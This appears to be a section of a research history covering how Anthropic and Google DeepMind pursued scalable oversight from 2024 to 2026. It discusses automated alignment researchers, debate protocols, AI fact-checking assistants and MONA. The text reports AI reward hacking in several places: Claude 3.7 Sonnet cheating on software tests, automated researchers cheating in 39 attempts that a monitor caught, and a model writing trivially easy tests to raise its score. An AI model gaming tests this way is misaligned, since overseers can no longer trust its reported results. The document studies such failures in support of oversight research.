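Claude can evidently search quickly for improvements once someone has built a good measure of success, but oversight is hardest where no such measure exists. Anthropic hopes to find a weak-to-strong method that works across many fields, and then use it to train Claude to judge fuzzier work.

### Failures that researchers can measure

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner addressed this limit in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They distinguish failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and flattery, from tasks that are hard to supervise, including scalable oversight itself. They consider it safer to automate work on measurable failures, because benchmarks can be used to test whether a fix works. On a hard-to-supervise task, an automated researcher's errors could get past a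 human judge.

The April study is hard to place in this scheme. Its researchers could calculate a PGR only because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system would not have.

Chen and colleagues assigned five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten measurable failures in small open models. For all ten, the best fix also improved results on a benchmark the copies had not seen. On the seven failures for which human safety researchers submitted ideas, Claude's best method beat the best human idea. The comparison was uneven, since the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while Claude's winner was the best of about 150 attempts. After the fixes, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the tests were too small for these drops to be statistically significant.

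The experiment closest to Leike's plan used Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, this brought the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

Claude models did most of the checking as well as the research. They reviewed the code for cheating, and in the main experiments' behavioural tests, one model was both auditor and judge. Shared blind spots, which worried the reader of Leike's post, could therefore affect both the fixes and the verdicts on them. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but that count excludes any cheating their monitor missed.

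### Reasons for continuing

Anthropic or its collaborators produced nearly all of this evidence, and their papers don't show how the company's leaders weighed oversight against other uses of staff and chips. The papers do report some failures that Anthropic could have left out, such as the lack of progress on fuzzy tasks and the flat result on Sonnet 4.

Experimental results explain the early steps fairly well. Radhakrishnan's team described the results it hoped to see before it began training, saw them, and proceeded. But results can't explain why Anthropic continued its oversight research after the disappointments of 2025, when the evidence would also have supported giving up on fuzzy tasks.

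Leadership is a stronger explanation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had helped develop debate and amplification at OpenAI, and two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Ben Mann, oversaw the sandwiching study, so researchers there probably didn't have to persuade their bosses that the subject mattered. Leike's arrival helps explain the program's later form, because weak-to-strong generalization and automated research were both central to his plan at OpenAI, but it can't explain why the program existed.

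Anthropic's stated mission is weaker evidence, since OpenAI also had a charitable mission and still dissolved its Superalignment team. Lazzaro quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and describes a trust whose members have no financial stake and can dismiss directors who fail to uphold that commitment, but she notes that it is unclear how this would work in practice.

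Anthropic's commercial interests mostly matched its safety goals. Bowman argued in 2023 that much of the value of future models would depend on whether people could trust answers they couldn't have found themselves, such as a list of promising molecules for a new drug. Leike's examples of misbehaviour in earlier models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to cheat on software tests, which is a product defect as well as a safety problem. Anthropic therefore had a business reason to fund much of this work, and we can't tell from its record whether it would have funded oversight research that had no use in its products.

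Short timelines made automating alignment research more urgent. Leike warned in January 2026 that AI research was becoming automated and that little time might be left to learn how to align superintelligence. But he was already trying to automate alignment research at OpenAI before his team had a deadline.

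## Google DeepMind: debate kept, other research dropped, 2024–2026

Debate had probably lost its central place at Anthropic by 2026, but it made up most of Google DeepMind's work on amplified oversight. Google DeepMind kept studying debate after Irving left for the UK institute and after a large experiment in 2024 gave lukewarm results. In the same period, its safety researchers dropped most of their work on sparse autoencoders, another method, after getting results that were not obviously worse than debate's.

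### Nine tasks for weak judges

Khan and colleagues had mainly tested debate with judges who couldn't read the story under discussion. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested it on a wider range of tasks. They used nine sets of questions, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The ninth combined text with images.

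Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, usually for three rounds, and four models each served as judge. Each judge also answered the questions alone and after questioning a single consultant. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy was an easy baseline to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate compared less favorably with the judges' unaided answers.

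| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, when only the debaters see the article | Debate compared with answering alone, on text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. When no information was hidden from these two judges, debate helped them slightly or not at all. Even on the reading tasks, judges did best when they could read the article.

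Some smaller findings were also discouraging. Judges did no better after three rounds than after one, and they did no better when debaters picked the most persuasive of four drafts. Stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate on the reading tasks but made little difference on the others, a weaker effect than Khan and colleagues had found.

The result most favourable to debate came from a version in which the model chose which answer to defend. This is closer to how a developer would use debate in training. The model chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges who heard only a consultant tended to accept whatever it had chosen. Judges who also heard an opponent were much better at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat worse at accepting a right one. Training on consultancy verdicts would therefore be more likely than training on debate verdicts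 to reinforce the model's mistakes.

All of these debaters were prompted to debate but had not been trained to win. Their training had also encouraged honesty, which may have handicapped the side defending the wrong answer.

### Blaming the judges

In August 2024 the company's AGI safety and alignment team published an account of its work. The team had 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted, after growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to that point. Its three main bets were amplified oversight, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and research on whether models have dangerous capabilities.

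The team was openly disappointed with the debate results. Based on theory, it had expected a debate to help a judge about as much as the article itself, but debates helped much less. The team thought the debaters' arguments were quite good and that the models were bad at judging them. It planned to train the judges to behave more like human judges, then train the debaters on the judges' verdicts, and see whether the gaps closed.

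There was some evidence for this diagnosis, since human judges had been more accurate than model judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. It was also convenient, because it let the team keep believing in debate after a weak result. But the team had at least named a next experiment that could prove the diagnosis wrong.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

The company's theorists were meanwhile working on obfuscated arguments, the long arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. Their earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could check, which is impractical for long arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* tries to do without this. In the original game, Bob had to say which of Alice's steps was wrong. In the new one he only has to say how likely each step is, and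 Alice has to show that his numbers are off:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives his probability that the true answer is yes. Alice receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can also say how they are related, for example that exactly one of them is false.
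4. These new numbers imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
5. Alice picks a subclaim and the process repeats, with higher stakes each round.
6. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that verdict.

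Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims. One of them must be false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules Bob would usually have lost, but now he can say that each subclaim is 90% likely and that exactly one is false. These numbers imply that Alice's answer is wrong, which matches what he said at the start, so she gains nothing from comparing the two. Suppose she then picks a subclaim and a person judges it straight away. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

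The game also has to protect an honest Alice from a Bob who doubts everything. If Bob keeps assigning low probabilities to true claims, he must eventually either raise those probabilities, which contradicts his earlier figures, or have a human judge rule against him. The stakes rise fast enough that Alice's gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

The central theorem is that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth, using only moderately more computing power than she has. The computing power he needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims per step, so each step must contain few subclaims.

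### Fragile arguments and Barnes's objection

An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable. Suppose the probability of misjudging each subclaim is at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability of reaching the wrong conclusion is then at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10, because ten 1% chances of error can add up to 10%.

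The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, this is about 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 for arguments as robust as the one about the drug. For arguments that depend on all ten steps, it is 10<sup>3</sup> = 1,000, which is also the number of branches in the whole tree, so the protocol doesn't reduce the work. The protocol is most useful where several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. If Alice can find only arguments that are less stable than the rules allow for, she may lose even when she is right.

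(The 2025 version defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.)

Barnes, who had run into obfuscated arguments at OpenAI, was impressed by the mathematics in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) but wasn't convinced that it should change many minds. She replied that a judge can always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that it is hard to do this without also ignoring honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples she had given in 2020. Jacob Pfau, who had worked on the UK institute's safety case, asked why the result shouldn't count as a substantial advance. He thought debate's practical value would depend on how much it costs to train a model this way.

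A protocol that fails by rejecting good arguments is much safer than one that fails by accepting bad ones. But a company that wants research advice from its model won't get much from the safer protocol if most good advice rests on unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving said they had not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments.

The protocol also assumes that the two debaters know roughly the same things. Irving acknowledged that if Alice were a much stronger model than Bob, she could make arguments he couldn't defend against. Systematic human bias is also a problem, because a person gives the final verdict. Irving's example was automated safety research, where people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work.

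Barnes also wanted experiments with people to meet a higher standard. She favoured well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate, and thought the test should be whether they get the right answer "with very high reliability". Researchers who aim only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Her own team had set a target of 90% in 2019. Irving agreed with her, and said that later experiments had too little statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments at all. The nine-task study is also open to Barnes's criticism, since it used no human judges and measured success against baselines.

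The first attempt to train models with the new protocol, reported in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), went badly. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, not just the size of the models. However, both players were copies of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, working on passages of several thousand words. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. Results from such weak players are poor evidence of what Google DeepMind could achieve with Gemini.

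### Checking facts with AI help

The company also studied simpler ways to help human supervisors. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) described an AI assistant that searches the web and reports whether a statement is true. The assistant was better at this than the people it was helping but worse than expert fact-checkers, so the project was a form of sandwiching. Bridgers's team had already seen people trust the assistant too much.

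*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gave the full results. People checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6%, and the AI alone 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%. Leaving only these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

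The researchers then tested different kinds of AI help for people checking these difficult sentences. Individuals scored 69.3% without help and 73.3% when they saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, the only help that made a significant difference overall. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they scored 86% if the verdict was right but did significantly worse than unaided people if it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score had the same drawback. Shah and colleagues had warned that raters "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. A one-round debate, in which people saw two AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts, neither helped nor hurt.

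Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the majority votes came from people who had seen the evidence. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the unaided votes were from the first round of the study and the assisted votes were from a later round open to the same people. In the last round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set. Seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the full report, with its verdict and confidence score, made people less accurate. A company that relied on this kind of assistant would have to keep checking whether it still helped.

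### Keeping the model's plans understandable

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained the model to stick to plans that the overseer already understands, rather than trying to strengthen the overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for the outcome of a whole series of actions, so the model may discover a strategy that scores well for reasons nobody can follow. MONA rewards each step separately, based partly on the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. This forecast must not depend on what actually happens.

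In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its score rose while its code remained poor. With MONA, the model got no extra reward for writing tests that made the coding step easier. Its visible score was lower, but its code did much better on a separate set of good tests.

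The method also keeps the model from learning excellent strategies that people fail to appreciate, such as the 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players. It can't prevent deception that takes only one step, so a developer would still need something like debate. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for current systems, whose risks they considered limited.

### Unpublished debate research and a turn to production

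The best evidence on the program's present state is *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). It reports that most of the effort in amplified oversight goes into experiments on various kinds of debate, "especially more recently". The team has not published this work, so outsiders can't tell whether better judges closed the gaps of 2024. The growing effort suggests that the researchers still think debate is promising, but it is not evidence of how well debate works.

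The wider team has changed more. It used to avoid working on current priorities for Gemini because they took a lot of effort and seemed like poor analogies for future risks. As late as 2024, one member guessed that working only on present-day safety practice would slow the team's research roughly tenfold. By 2026, a new area called Deep Alignment was working closely with the Gemini teams to get its methods into production. Shah and Farquhar gave three reasons for the change. Today's models probably resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, so progress on them may carry over. Choices made now may also affect how well later models are aligned. Finally, the team wanted to be prepared in case Gemini models soon drive AI research themselves.

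The last reason is more a precaution than a prediction. Rohin Shah, who heads the team, told Wiblin in December 2025 that he expected years, not months, between the first automated AI researchers and a full intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Shorter timelines may explain some of the new production work, but not why debate survived, since the team still had to show that debate works in training.

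### Why sparse autoencoders lost their place

In 2024 the team's interpretability research focused on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, in the hope that each one corresponds to a concept people can recognise. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that had not appeared in the training data. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's internal activity.

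The probe was nearly perfect, even on requests disguised in new ways. A classifier that used a single signal from the autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 signals handled familiar kinds of requests but did clearly worse on new ones. Adapting the autoencoders to chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues called this disheartening but didn't think it justified a change of direction by itself. They were persuaded because other projects had also reported poor results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), for example, showed that simpler methods could match the autoencoders' apparent successes. The two studies were not entirely independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team, co-wrote both. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if the tool were a big step forward, it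 should not be so hard to find tasks where it beat the alternatives.

The team moved most of its effort away from autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's new policy of working directly on important problems and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to work at Anthropic in which a simple way of steering a model worked better than complex ones. The team still released a new set of autoencoders for outside researchers.

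Debate had also failed to beat a simple baseline convincingly, yet the team kept it. One good reason is that the autoencoders had been fairly tested on a job they were supposed to do, while nobody had yet trained the debaters or judges for theirs. The team could also replace autoencoders with linear probes, which needed little compute and worked so well that the team later helped put them into Gemini's defences against misuse. The simple alternative to debate, a weak judge answering alone, may do as well on exam questions, but it can't supervise a system that knows far more than the judge.

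Debate also had stronger theoretical support. Its supporters could prove what ideal players would do, while the case for autoencoders rested partly on the hope that models contain a definite set of true concepts, and Smith and colleagues had come to doubt that they do. Personal loyalty to debate is a less likely reason that DeepMind kept it, since Shah co-wrote both the nine-task study and the negative report on autoencoders.

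These reasons justified continuing the research on debate, but they also make it hard to say when the team should stop. The August 2024 plan offers a fair test. If trained judges and debaters still can't beat direct answering on tasks where the judge sees everything the debaters see, there will be much less reason to treat debate more generously than autoencoders.

### Implementation and leadership

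Good results would not guarantee that Google would use debate to train Gemini. Shah told Wiblin that his team had plenty of ideas and that the bottleneck was implementing them. Each version of Gemini is a single set of weights that must meet perhaps a hundred requirements, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make something else worse. Google can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah advised outsiders to treat Google as apathetic rather than hostile, and to show exactly what it should do and why this wouldn't cause problems elsewhere.

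Critics of AI companies are more inclined to blame the companies' leaders, as Leike did at OpenAI. One reader of the August 2024 account was alarmed that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, contained no firm commitments. Wiblin suggested a different problem, that such a fragile process would make it hard to respond quickly to new dangers. Shah partly agreed, but said the company could more easily change the filters that operate outside the model.

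Shah's account is believable, and it explains why he increasingly wanted software engineers who would "do the obvious thing and land it". But the company's leaders are still responsible, because they can decide which safety changes come first and how many people work on them. Shah pointed out that DeepMind had voluntarily funded an AGI safety team since before he joined. That is real support, though he runs the team and has reason to speak well of his employer.

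Both explanations apply to the linear probes. The probes required complex changes to many parts of Google's systems, and Shah and Farquhar credit the Frontier Safety Framework with getting the company to start on such measures well before it needed them. Training Gemini by debate would probably be harder, because it would change the model's weights, which Shah described as the most constrained part of the product.
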